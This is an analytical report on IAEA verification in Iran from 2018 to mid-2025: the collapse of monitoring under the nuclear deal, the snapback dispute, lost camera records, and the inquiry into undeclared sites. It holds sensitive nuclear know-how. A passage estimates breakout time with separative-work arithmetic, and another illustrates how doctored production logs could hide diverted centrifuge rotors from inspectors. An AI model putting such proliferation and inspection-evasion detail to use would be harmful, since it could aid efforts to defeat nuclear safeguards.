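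The public record is not enough to settle this. Trump named no site that inspectors had asked to see and Iran had refused to open. But an agency that avoids asking for difficult sites can also say it has seen everything it asked for, and confidentiality prevented Amano from listing the visits. In its May 2018 report, the agency confirmed that inspectors had reached all the sites they needed to, but added that "timely and proactive cooperation" from Iran would enhance confidence. In the agency's usual language, that probably means Iran had been slow to cooperate at least once.

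A week before the withdrawal, Israel published files from Iran's earlier weapons work, and Trump cited them as proof that the deal rested on a lie. But in remarks collected in the Arms Control Association's *International Support for the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Jean-Yves Le Drian, the French foreign minister, said the files made the deal more relevant because it permanently banned that kind of work.

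In a statement published by the German Missions in the United States, the leaders of France, Germany and the United Kingdom asked Washington not to obstruct the other parties and urged Iran to keep cooperating with inspectors. They disagreed with Trump mostly about the terms of the deal, not about what inspectors had found. Trump thought the deal was bad even if Iran obeyed it, so a perfect IAEA report would not have resolved his objection. Amano had explained at Harvard that the agency's role is to report what it finds, and that the parties "pass judgement on compliance".

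### From compliance to five announced steps

The United States brought back its sanctions in August and November 2018, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. The EU made it illegal for European firms to obey them, and in January 2019 the three European governments set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade without dollars. Neither measure had much effect. Large firms cared more about the American market than the Iranian one, and INSTEX did not complete its first transaction until March 2020.

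Iran stayed within the main limits for almost fourteen months after the US withdrawal, while losing most of the benefits it had been promised. It complained to the Joint Commission, which could do little about sanctions imposed by a government that had left the deal. In early May 2019, the United States threatened sanctions on anyone who helped Iran export surplus enriched uranium or store heavy water abroad. Iran had used these exports to stay under its stockpile limits. It could still have stayed under them by diluting uranium or producing less, but the threat gave it a convenient reason to exceed those limits first.

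On 8 May 2019, a year after the withdrawal, Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water. He said Iran would go further unless the remaining parties restored its oil and banking trade within 60 days. According to the European External Action Service, the Europeans replied that they would "reject any ultimatums" and judge Iran's compliance by its performance, and they noted the IAEA's key role in verifying that compliance. Iran then took four more steps to reduce its compliance.

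| Iran's announcement | Limit it dropped | What inspectors then found |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | 205 kg of enriched uranium on 1 July, against 202.8 kg allowed |
| July 2019 | Enrichment level | Enrichment above 3.67% on 8 July, later up to 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Centrifuge research | Newer models going in at the pilot plant, and soon accumulating enriched uranium |
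| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Gas entering the centrifuges there on 9 November |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges | No immediate increase in the main hall at Natanz, then IR-2m machines enriching there in November 2020 |

The first excess was about 1%, and the agency reported it the same day. The rise in enrichment from 3.67% to 4.5% was also well beyond the online monitor's margin of error. The early steps were small enough for Iran to reverse within weeks, but their effect grew with time. Iran's stock of enriched uranium rose from about 370 kg in early November 2019 to 1,020 kg in February 2020, enough for a breakout starting from enriched rather than natural uranium. By November 2020 the stock was about 2,440 kg, twelve times the limit.

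Nobody seriously disputed the measurements, but governments disagreed about whether Iran was entitled to stop meeting its commitments. Rouhani cited paragraph 26 of the deal, which contains Iran's warning that it could do so if sanctions returned. France, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected that reading. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government accepted that the deal's terms let Iran stop once American sanctions had returned. The three European governments took the case to the Joint Commission in January 2020 under the deal's dispute procedure. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, answered that Iran had already exhausted that procedure over the American withdrawal. The Europeans did not go on to the Security Council, and the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the procedure had led any government to act.

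### Why Iran kept the inspectors

Iran left the deal's extra monitoring in place through all five steps. It continued to apply the Additional Protocol, and inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow every day. Rafael Grossi, who succeeded Amano after his death in July 2019, reported in November 2020 that the agency had "not observed any change" in Iran's cooperation with monitoring under the deal. However, Iran expelled one inspector from Natanz in October 2019 after an alarm at the gate that it blamed on traces of explosives. In the first half of 2020, it also delayed visits to two undeclared places that the agency was investigating separately.

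On Iran's reading of paragraph 26, it could have stopped the monitoring when it stopped observing the limits. Its officials partly explained why it didn't by describing every step as reversible and by saying, when they announced the last one, that cooperation with the IAEA would continue. The rest of Iran's reasoning has to be inferred from its situation.

Iran was trying to pressure the Europeans into providing trade, so it needed them to believe its numbers and see how limited each step was. If Iran had announced that it was slightly over the limit and then locked the inspectors out, European governments would have had to consider much worse possibilities. Instead, the IAEA reported 205 kg, and they knew that Iran was over by about two kilograms. The agency's reports were therefore useful to Iran as well as to the governments that wanted to catch it breaking the limits.

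Keeping inspectors also reduced several risks for Iran. Any of the three European governments could start snapback, and ending the monitoring would have been one of the most likely reasons for them to do so. Ending it would also have put Russia and China in a difficult position and given Israel or the United States a stronger argument for an attack. Iran also had reason to wait for the American election of November 2020, since a new president might return to the deal, and an unbroken monitoring record would make a return easier to negotiate. Finally, Iran could still use the threat of ending the monitoring as leverage. By January 2020 it had dropped all the main operational limits, so inspectors' access was one of the few important concessions it had left to withdraw.

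### The American snapback attempt of August 2020

A UN embargo on arms sales to and from Iran was due to end in October 2020. On 14 August, the Trump administration asked the Security Council to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, abstained.

Six days later Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran in order to start snapback. The IAEA's measurements supported his claim, since they showed Iran's uranium stock at about ten times the limit. But only a "participant" in the deal could send such a notice. American lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant and has no provision for removing it. Almost all the other Council members answered that a country could not use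 the rights of a deal it had abandoned. Trump had strengthened their case in 2018 by signing a memorandum on "ceasing United States participation".

The American argument had some basis, because the resolution names the United States and its drafters had not provided for a party that left. But no court could rule on it. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members opposed the move. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said there was no consensus and took no further action. Niger, which held it in September, did the same. The United States declared on 19 September that the UN sanctions were back. Most other governments ignored the declaration, the UN Secretariat did nothing to apply the sanctions, and the arms embargo ended on schedule.

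The drafters had protected snapback from vetoes but had not planned for a dispute over whether anyone had validly started it. The outcome therefore depended on what most of the Council was willing to recognise. The quality of the IAEA's evidence made no difference, because the other members rejected the American notice for reasons unrelated to Iran's conduct.

### The law of December 2020

On 27 November 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead on a road near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel. Within days, parliament, where opponents of the deal had held a majority since elections that February, approved a bill. The Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, passed it on 2 December.

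The law ordered the atomic energy organisation to produce at least 120 kg of uranium a year enriched to 20%, install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges and build a plant for uranium metal. If 120 kg refers to the mass of the uranium rather than the gas, a year's output would be almost enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The law also required the government to end inspectors' extra access under the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures if the other parties had not restored Iran's banking and oil trade within two months. Officials who failed to carry out the law could be punished.

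Rouhani's government opposed the bill and said it would damage diplomacy. Before the law passed, Iran's leaders could choose when to take each step and how far to go. The law removed much of that discretion shortly before Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021. Biden had promised to return to the deal if Iran resumed compliance, and his administration would have about a month to agree terms with Iran before the deadline.

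Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow on 4 January, and inspectors confirmed it that day. The two governments did not reach an agreement in the weeks that followed. On 15 February Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the extra monitoring on 23 February.

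## How Iran removed the extra monitoring, 2021 to June 2025

In a letter of 15 February 2021, Iran listed eight measures it would stop, including the Additional Protocol, Modified Code 3.1, the electronic monitoring devices, the tracking of ore concentrate and centrifuge parts, and the deal's access procedure. Its safeguards agreement stayed in force, so inspectors could still enter Natanz and Fordow and measure the uranium there. Over the next four years, Iran removed the rest of the extra monitoring in stages while raising its enrichment level from 20% to 60%.

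### The recordings that stayed in Iran

Grossi wrote to Salehi on 11 February, warning that the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work. He then flew to Tehran, and on 21 February the two men agreed to what the IAEA calls a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" lasting up to three months.

Under this understanding, the cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seal. Inspectors could service the equipment about every three months but not view the recordings. Iran would release the data if it returned to its commitments under the deal. Murphy (2021), in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*, calls this a "black-box-type system". The arrangement complied with Iran's new law, because inspectors received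 nothing beyond what the safeguards agreement gave them, and it meant the gap in the agency's records could still be filled later.

It was a clever compromise, but it only postponed verification. If someone had carried rotors out of a workshop in April 2021, a camera might have filmed it, but nobody at the IAEA would have known until Iran released the recordings. The cameras could therefore deter cheating only if Iran expected to rejoin the deal and hand the recordings over. In the meantime, they gave other governments no warning.

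The two sides extended the understanding once, to 24 June 2021. It then lapsed without a public renewal, although the equipment kept running. The day before it lapsed, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts and destroyed some of the agency's equipment there. Iran removed the workshop's four cameras. On 12 September it agreed to let inspectors service equipment and replace the storage media, but then kept the inspectors out of the Karaj workshop. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that both sides had understood the workshop to be excluded because of a criminal investigation. Grossi reported that the agreement excluded no location, according to the Congressional Research Service.

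Inspectors installed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021. Iran soon moved production of centrifuge rotors and bellows to Esfahan, and the cameras were moved there in January. The IAEA said it could not rule out production at Karaj while the cameras were missing. Because of that gap of about six months, the agency could no longer fully reconstruct Iran's production of these parts, even if Iran handed over every surviving recording.

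### The removal of the cameras in June 2022

On 8 June 2022 the Board of Governors passed a resolution, proposed by the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, that criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The traces were the subject of a separate inquiry under Iran's safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency to remove monitoring equipment that the safeguards agreement did not require. Between 9 and 11 June inspectors took down 27 cameras, the Natanz enrichment monitor and the heavy water flow meter, and stored them under seal at the sites. About 40 other cameras remained in Iran, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

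Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's nuclear programme, said it was unacceptable for the agency to behave inappropriately while Iran was cooperating. Grossi warned that without cameras Iran could make centrifuges and send them to unknown places. Israel Hayom's *Iran pulls UN nuke cameras in possible fatal blow to deal* (2022) quotes him as saying, "When we lose this, then it's anybody's guess." He thought the agency could still recover if the cameras returned within three to four weeks. Iran did not allow any of them back for almost eleven months.

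Inspectors still had a good view of Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA listed in its report of 31 May 2025 when it had last verified each part of the deal:

| Subject | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at Fordow | 28 May 2025 |
| Enrichment at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Stocks of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 |
| The reactor at Arak | 14 May 2025 |
| Production of centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 |
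| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Section T, on weapons-design work | February 2021 |
| Undeclared places, under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 |

Even at the enrichment plants, inspectors could verify less than before. They had regular access but could no longer insist on daily visits. They also lost the right to measure uranium still inside the centrifuges and pipes, so at Natanz's main plant they could verify the enriched uranium only after the operator had removed it. The agency's figure for Iran's total stock therefore relied on Iranian estimates for a small share of the material.

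### Why the agency could not repair the record

After a gap in the monitoring record, inspectors can measure enriched uranium again, but a count of centrifuge parts is much harder to verify.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors had counted 10,000 rotors when Iran removed the cameras. Two years later, Iran shows them 16,000, with workshop logs for the extra 6,000. The logs would match the count even if the workshop had made 7,000 rotors and Iran had moved 1,000 to a hidden plant and left them out of the logs. Inspectors could look for inconsistencies in carbon fibre purchases or wear on machine tools, but they couldn't detect the missing 1,000 from the count.

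The agency described how it would try to fill the gap in its knowledge if Iran returned to the deal. It would first test whether the sealed recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and genuine, then compare them with new Iranian declarations. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) noted that this meant reviewing about a year and a half of video. Iran would also have to supply all its production records, which inspectors would check using the Additional Protocol. Inspectors would have no recordings to compare with the records for the months after June 2022.

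The IAEA became more pessimistic as the gap grew. In September 2022 it foresaw "considerable challenges" even if Iran supplied everything. In November it added that the uncertainty would increase the longer the situation lasted. By February 2023 it had concluded that it "would not be able to re-establish continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. It would have to draw up a new baseline, and could not rule out that Iran had produced far more in the meantime than inspectors had previously seen at declared sites. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost this continuity and that "it will not be possible to restore" it.

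A new baseline would still have been useful, because inspectors could have watched production from that day on and stopped the uncertainty from growing.

### What inspectors found at Fordow in early 2023

The agency's remaining powers still worked well at a declared plant. In November 2022 Iran told the agency that it would link two cascades at Fordow, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, to enrich uranium to 60%. In response, the agency inspected the plant more often, sometimes without advance notice, which the safeguards agreement allows.

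Inspectors made one of those visits on 16 January 2023. After they left that day, Iran changed the connections between the two cascades without telling the agency. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, five days later. The IAEA reported that it was inconsistent with Article 45 of the safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to declare such modifications in advance.

On 22 January, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant draws off its product. The laboratory found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapons grade. In a letter of 20 February, Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" while it was starting up the process or replacing a feed cylinder.

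This was plausible. Enrichment levels can overshoot briefly while a cascade is settling, and the agency had found a smaller overshoot, to 63%, when Iran first enriched to 60% in April 2021. Inspectors also sampled the cylinder that had collected all of Fordow's 60% product since November and found that its contents were no more than 60% enriched. A few particles could come from a tiny amount of gas, so they were not evidence that Iran had accumulated uranium at 84%. The agency later considered the question resolved. *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq's Escalation Playbook in the 1990s* (Menton, 2024) reports that the agency did not think Iran was diverting highly enriched uranium from Fordow to a secret weapons programme.

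The agency presented the episode as proof that it could detect changes in good time. This claim was fair for the pipework, which inspectors noticed within days. The particles took longer to account for, because Iran's explanation came four weeks after the sampling. The lost enrichment monitor would not have helped, since it had been at Natanz. None of the remaining tools could show whether Iran was running similar cascades at an undeclared site.

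### The joint statement and the loss of experienced inspectors

Grossi returned to Tehran in early March 2023, while the questions about Fordow were still open. In a joint statement on 4 March, Iran offered more cooperation on the undeclared sites and agreed to let the agency carry out "further appropriate verification and monitoring activities". Grossi told reporters that these activities were the measures Iran had suspended in 2021. The statement was vaguer than his account, and the two sides still had to agree on the details.

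Iran and the IAEA carried out part of the statement. On 2 and 3 May inspectors put cameras back in the Esfahan workshops that made rotors and bellows. The agency also installed devices at Fordow and the Natanz pilot plant to monitor the enrichment level of the most highly enriched uranium produced there. But the cameras restored only part of the old monitoring system, and the IAEA said it would still need Iranian declarations and records to check the recordings against. In November Grossi told the Board that implementation had "come to a standstill". Iran blamed the agency for refusing to discuss how to carry out the statement. Meetings in 2024 and 2025 did not restart implementation.

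Iran had meanwhile barred some of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Under its safeguards agreement, a state can reject individual inspectors or later withdraw its approval of them, which the agency calls de-designation. On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew approval from several specialists in enrichment technology, after recently doing the same to another inspector. They made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*. He conceded that the agreement formally permitted the step but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented".

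At a Board meeting that week, the four Western governments had called on Iran to cooperate. Iran's foreign ministry said Iran was retaliating for their "political abuses", according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*, a group of states replied at the Board that withdrawing approvals and refusing visas contradicted what Iran had promised in March.

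In May 2025 the agency still had 124 inspectors approved for Iran, not far below the 130 to 150 foreseen in the deal. But it had lost expertise, so the number of inspectors does not show how much its work suffered. A newcomer can check a seal or weigh a cylinder, but an inspector who has spent years in the cascade halls is more likely to notice that someone has rearranged the pipes.

### How close Iran was to a bomb's worth of uranium

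While the monitoring shrank, Iran's stock became both larger and more highly enriched:

| Date | All enriched uranium | Uranium gas at up to 20% | Uranium gas at up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | 18 kg | None |
| February 2023 | 3,761 kg | 435 kg | 87.5 kg |
| February 2025 | 8,294 kg | 607 kg | 274.8 kg |
| May 2025 | 9,248 kg | 275 kg | 408.6 kg |

The figures are for the mass of the uranium alone. The stock at 20% fell in 2025 because Iran was using it to make 60% material. In December 2024 Iran had begun feeding Fordow's two linked IR-6 cascades with uranium at 20% instead of 5%, so the same machines could produce far more 60% uranium. Iran's output of 60% uranium rose from about 7 kg a month in the winter of 2022–23 to almost 40 kg a month in the spring of 2025. The agency later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked.

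The formula for separative work shows how this affected breakout time. An operator with plenty of 60% uranium and little time would leave some of the U-235 in the waste. If the waste is 20% U-235, each kilogram of weapons-grade (90%) uranium needs (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 1.75 kg of feed and about 2.24 units of separative work. One significant quantity, 27.8 kg, therefore takes about 49 kg of feed and 62 units of work.

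The agency's figures for what went into and came out of Fordow in early 2025 imply that each IR-6 centrifuge did roughly 6 units of enrichment work a year. At that rate, the 350 machines already enriching uranium to 60% could have produced enough for one bomb in about 11 days. If Iran had also used the 870 other IR-6 machines operating there, it would have taken about three days.

| | Deal's limits | Mid-2025 |
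|---|---|---|
| Total enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | Over 9,200 kg |
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% |
| Advanced cascades installed at the main Natanz plant | None | 65 |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None | Up to 60% |
| Work needed for one bomb's worth | About 3,940 units | About 62 units |
| Time needed for one bomb's worth | About a year | About 3 to 11 days |

The whole stock of 440.9 kg would have been enough for nine such quantities, which all the operating IR-6 machines at Fordow could have produced in about four weeks. The IAEA's threshold of 42 kg at 60% gives ten quantities, because it doesn't allow for the U-235 that an enrichment plant leaves in its waste. These estimates assume that the machines ran steadily and that Iran could rearrange the cascades quickly. The estimates leave out the extra day or two the cascades might have needed to settle at the new level, and the time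 needed to build the weapon.

With breakout this fast, the timing of inspections became critical. In January 2023 the agency discovered Iran's change to the Fordow cascades five days after it was made. By mid-2025 a breakout could have taken less than five days, though the agency had increased its visits since the Fordow discovery and installed the new enrichment monitors.

The stock also made the missing centrifuge records more dangerous. A secret plant starting from natural uranium would have needed at least about a thousand advanced centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb in a year. Starting with 49 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could have made that amount in about three weeks. Iran would first have had to take the uranium from a declared store, and inspectors would probably have noticed at their next visit. But they would then have had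 to find a small plant without knowing how many centrifuges Iran had built and without the Additional Protocol's right to visit undeclared places.

### Whether access was a fair bargaining chip

Iran said it was responding to the United States breaking the deal. This was a serious argument for its decision in February 2021 to end the extra monitoring. Paragraph 36 of the deal, which Iran relied on, allowed a party to treat an unresolved complaint as grounds to stop its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran had accepted the monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, which the United States had withdrawn almost three years earlier. Iranian officials also said they were willing to resume all their commitments if the deal was restored.

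France, Germany and the United Kingdom had already rejected Iran's claim that it was entitled to reduce its compliance. They had stayed in the deal, and they lost information about the programme because the United States had left it. But the negotiators had bargained for access in 2015, so it could hardly be exempt from bargaining later.

The European and American position was much stronger on duties that Iran owed regardless of the deal or sanctions relief. In February 2021, Grossi reminded Iran that Modified Code 3.1 was a legal obligation and that the safeguards agreement had no procedure for suspending it. That agreement also required Iran to declare the change at Fordow.

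The timing of the later steps also counts against Iran. It removed the cameras after a Board resolution about undeclared uranium, and barred the inspectors after four governments criticised it at another Board meeting. The United States had withdrawn from the deal years before either step. Iran could say, as its atomic energy organisation did in 2022, that its cooperation had been voluntary and that nobody appreciated it. But the inquiry into the uranium traces rested on the safeguards agreement, so Iran was punishing the agency for an inquiry that Iran was legally bound to accept. If other states followed this example, inspectors would have a reason to soften their reports to keep their access.

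Menton doubts that restricting access gives a government much leverage. She compares Iran with Iraq, which stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, after they had dismantled most of its nuclear weapons programme. American leaders took the refusal as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which helped them justify the 2003 invasion. Iran's case differs because its enrichment programme was large and growing and inspectors were still in the country. Its restrictions had not brought back sanctions relief by June 2025, but neither had the years of full monitoring before 2021, so its leaders may have thought they had little to lose. But if Iran had hidden no centrifuges, the restrictions deprived it of the best evidence of that.

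## The investigation of undeclared sites, 2018 to 2025

The uranium traces that led to the Board's resolution of June 2022 were found in an inquiry that grew out of an Israeli intelligence operation. The IAEA had to decide what to do with evidence that Israel had stolen from Iran, and whether it could use that evidence without acting, or seeming to act, on Israel's behalf.

### The archive and the warehouse at Turquzabad

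In 2018 Israeli agents raided a warehouse in Tehran and took the archive of the Amad Plan, an Iranian nuclear weapons programme that formally ended in 2003. The IAEA has a complete copy of the archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran also had a "secret atomic warehouse" in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. An American official disputed this, saying that the intelligence agencies had long known of the building and that it held documents, not nuclear equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Officials Dispute Netanyahu's Secret Iranian Nuclear Site Claim*.

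Amano replied on 2 October in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, which did not mention Israel. He said that the agency uses all relevant information but "does not take any information at face value", and that it sends inspectors "only when needed". Prime Minister Netanyahu's office answered the same day in *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018* (2018). It said that there was "no reason to wait" and that the agency should send people with Geiger counters at once.

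Amano had good reason to be careful. If inspectors had rushed to the site because Netanyahu publicly demanded it, Iran could have called them Israel's agents, and other governments might have learned to use the agency to harass their rivals. But waiting gave Iran more time to clear the site. When inspectors went to Turquzabad in 2019, the containers were gone and Iran had altered the ground. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. An earlier visit might have found more, although Iran may have moved the containers before Netanyahu spoke.

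### Questions about three more places

In July and August 2019, the agency also sent Iran separate letters with questions about three places linked to the old weapons programme, and attached the information behind each question. Grossi's first report on the matter, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2020), described the exchange without naming the places, which later became known as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan.

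The agency wanted to know about a disc of natural uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian, which someone might have drilled and treated with hydrogen in 2002 or 2003. It suspected that Varamin had been a small plant for converting uranium ore, and that Marivan had been a test site for conventional explosives where engineers prepared to use neutron detectors.

Iran did not answer the letters or the reminders that followed. In late January 2020 the agency used the Additional Protocol to request access to Varamin and Marivan within days. It did not ask to visit Lavisan-Shian, where Iran's demolition had left nothing useful to sample. Iran refused both visits. It wrote that it "will not recognize any allegation on past activities", citing the deal and the resolution of December 2015 that had closed the Board's consideration of Iran's past weapons work.

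Iran also objected to the source of the agency's information. In its *Communication dated 4 March 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020), Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA argued that the Protocol obliges the agency to give reasons for a visit, and that papers Israel said it had taken in a secret operation were neither authentic nor a valid reason. The Mission also argued that accepting them would set a bad precedent.

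The Protocol's duty to give reasons does not limit where the agency may get its information, though the precedent was a real concern. The agency also used information from outside the Israeli papers. In May 2020 it sent Iran more material, some from open sources and some from what Iran itself had told inspectors in 2003. Grossi set this out in his second report, the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), dated 5 June. By then Iran had kept inspectors out for more than four months.

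### The Board's vote and the visits of 2020

On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to give access without delay. Twenty-five members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and seven abstained. The vote was the Board's first formal challenge to Iran in eight years, according to The Iran Primer (2020), which collects the governments' statements. Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, said that no country had previously refused a request under the Additional Protocol.

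Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, replied that any undeclared work at these places had involved little nuclear material and stopped 16 or 17 years earlier, so it posed no proliferation risk. China's ambassador said that the agency's staff had told the Board the issue was not urgent. Both were probably right about the urgency. But the visits were meant to check whether Iran had declared all its uranium, and if a state can refuse such checks because the work happened long ago, it has a reason to stall until enough time has passed.

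Ulyanov had a stronger point about intelligence when he complained that the agency had "no clear rules" for using information from other countries. Grossi answered that the agency subjected such information to "dogged technical and scientific analysis", as Davenport reported in *IAEA Board Presses Iran* (2020). Outsiders cannot check that analysis, since the agency does not publicly discuss the information it receives.

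In Tehran on 26 August, Grossi and Salehi settled the dispute over access. They wrote in their joint statement (IAEA, 2020) that Iran was "voluntarily" providing access, although the agency had always held that Iran was obliged to. In return, the agency stated that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions and would not ask to visit other undeclared places. Iran also accepted that the issues were "exclusively related to nuclear material and activities subject to safeguards", which made it harder to argue later that the agency was simply reopening the weapons file.

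Inspectors visited both sites that year and found man-made uranium particles at each. At Marivan they could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished.

### Why the agency did not use the 24-day procedure

The agency did not invoke the deal's access procedure, though it covered undeclared nuclear material and seemed to fit this case. Grossi told Iran that his requests rested on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, and were "not related" to verifying the deal. If the agency had invoked the procedure on 26 January 2020, the deadline would have passed on 19 February. Iran kept the inspectors out for another six months.

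He gave no further reason, but several are easy to infer. A request for access needed five votes in the Joint Commission, and since the American withdrawal the Western members had only four. Russia and China both opposed even the Board's resolution, which they could not block because no country has a veto there. A defeat in the commission would have given Iran an official excuse for its refusal.

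Using the deal's procedure to gain access would also have supported Iran's legal argument that the deal had settled all questions about its past, and weakened the agency's position that Iran had to account for its uranium whether or not there was a deal. If Iran had refused access under that procedure, the refusal could have led to snapback at a time when the Europeans were trying to keep the deal alive.

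The choice helped after February 2021, when Iran stopped applying both the deal's procedure and the Additional Protocol. The agency could keep asking about the uranium it had already found because its inquiry was also based on the safeguards agreement.

### Iran's explanations

The agency's conclusions about the four sites became more detailed over the next five years. Iran disputed almost all of them, most fully in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

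| Site | What the agency concluded | What happened to the site | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran used uranium metal to make neutron sources in 2003 | Iran razed it in 2003 and 2004 | The city took the land for a road |
| Varamin | A pilot plant converted uranium from 1999 to 2003 | Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004 | A plant extracted sodium sulphate there |
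| Marivan | Iran tested explosives for a bomb design in 2003 | Clearing began in July 2019 | It was a mine and a place for defusing old munitions; scrap collectors tore down a building |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored material or equipment from the old programme until 2018 | Someone removed the containers in 2018 | It was an ordinary storage yard |

Some of these accounts were weak. Inspectors found no sodium sulphate at Varamin. Iran replied, correctly, that this did not prove there had never been any, but uranium particles had survived the site's demolition and the sixteen years after it. Iran had a better explanation for the particles at Marivan, where it said another country had once run a mine and a chemical laboratory. In May 2023 the agency called this explanation "possible" and had no more questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.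 The agency still concluded that Iran had carried out the explosives tests.

Iran eventually blamed sabotage for the material found at Turquzabad and Varamin, but offered no proof when it first suggested this in 2022. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA accuses Iran of enriching uranium over ‘deal limit’* (2022) found the explanation "not easy to believe" because of how the material was distributed. In 2025 Iran said its security services had found new clues. By then the agency had reported that particles from Turquzabad matched others from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, an Iranian research site. If they did match, a saboteur would have needed uranium like that in one of Iran's own laboratories. Iran said it had never seen the agency's evidence for the match, and the evidence isn't public.

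These results also bear on the 2015 argument over what Iran could hide in 24 days. Demolition at Varamin left traces of uranium, as the deal's defenders had predicted. But the particles at Turquzabad proved only that uranium had been there, not where the rest of it had gone.

### The uranium that inspectors could weigh

The metal disc led to evidence that did not depend on Israel. Iran had told the agency in 2003 that it had made uranium metal in experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. In 2020 inspectors decided to measure that metal again. Iran later dissolved it at the Esfahan conversion plant, and in March 2022 the inspectors found that the amount did not match what Iran had declared.

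Iran submitted corrected accounts in February 2024, and the agency considered the discrepancy at Esfahan settled. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the new figures implied Iran had understated how much uranium was at the laboratory in 2003 and 2004, which raised the question of where the extra uranium had gone. In October 2024 Iran withdrew the correction, and this reopened the discrepancy at Esfahan as well. Iran maintains that the material was under the agency's seal all along and that nothing is missing.

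Albright and colleagues write that the agency traced the uranium metal used at Lavisan-Shian to about 10 kg that Iran had made without declaring it. That much natural uranium contains about 71 g of U-235, which is less than 0.3% of the 25 kg in the agency's significant quantity and too little for a bomb. The missing uranium mattered because it showed that Iran's declarations had been incomplete, and because the agency could not tell whether Iran had left out anything else.

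### The report of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of past and present issues. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). In it the agency linked the sites for the first time. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that what was left of the programme had gone to Turquzabad.

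Albright and colleagues list the new details. In 2003 Iran carried out four explosive tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical systems for compressing a bomb's core. It also planned a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of bomb material. The agency did not know whether that test took place. When Iran emptied Varamin, it sorted the equipment into 13 containers and marked five as essential. Grossi also reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

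But he also told the Board that the agency had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme. Kelsey Davenport quotes the line in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* and adds that American intelligence agencies had reached the same view. She thought the evidence of past violations was clear, but warned against a resolution while the United States and Iran were still negotiating, because Iran would take it as a provocation.

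### The finding of 12 June 2025

The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a resolution anyway. The Board adopted it on 12 June with 19 votes in favour, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and, according to DW, two did not vote. Five years earlier, 25 members had voted for a milder resolution.

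In the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, which is much weaker than finding that Iran had diverted some. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, and it put off reporting the case to the Security Council. The four governments that proposed the resolution called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran.

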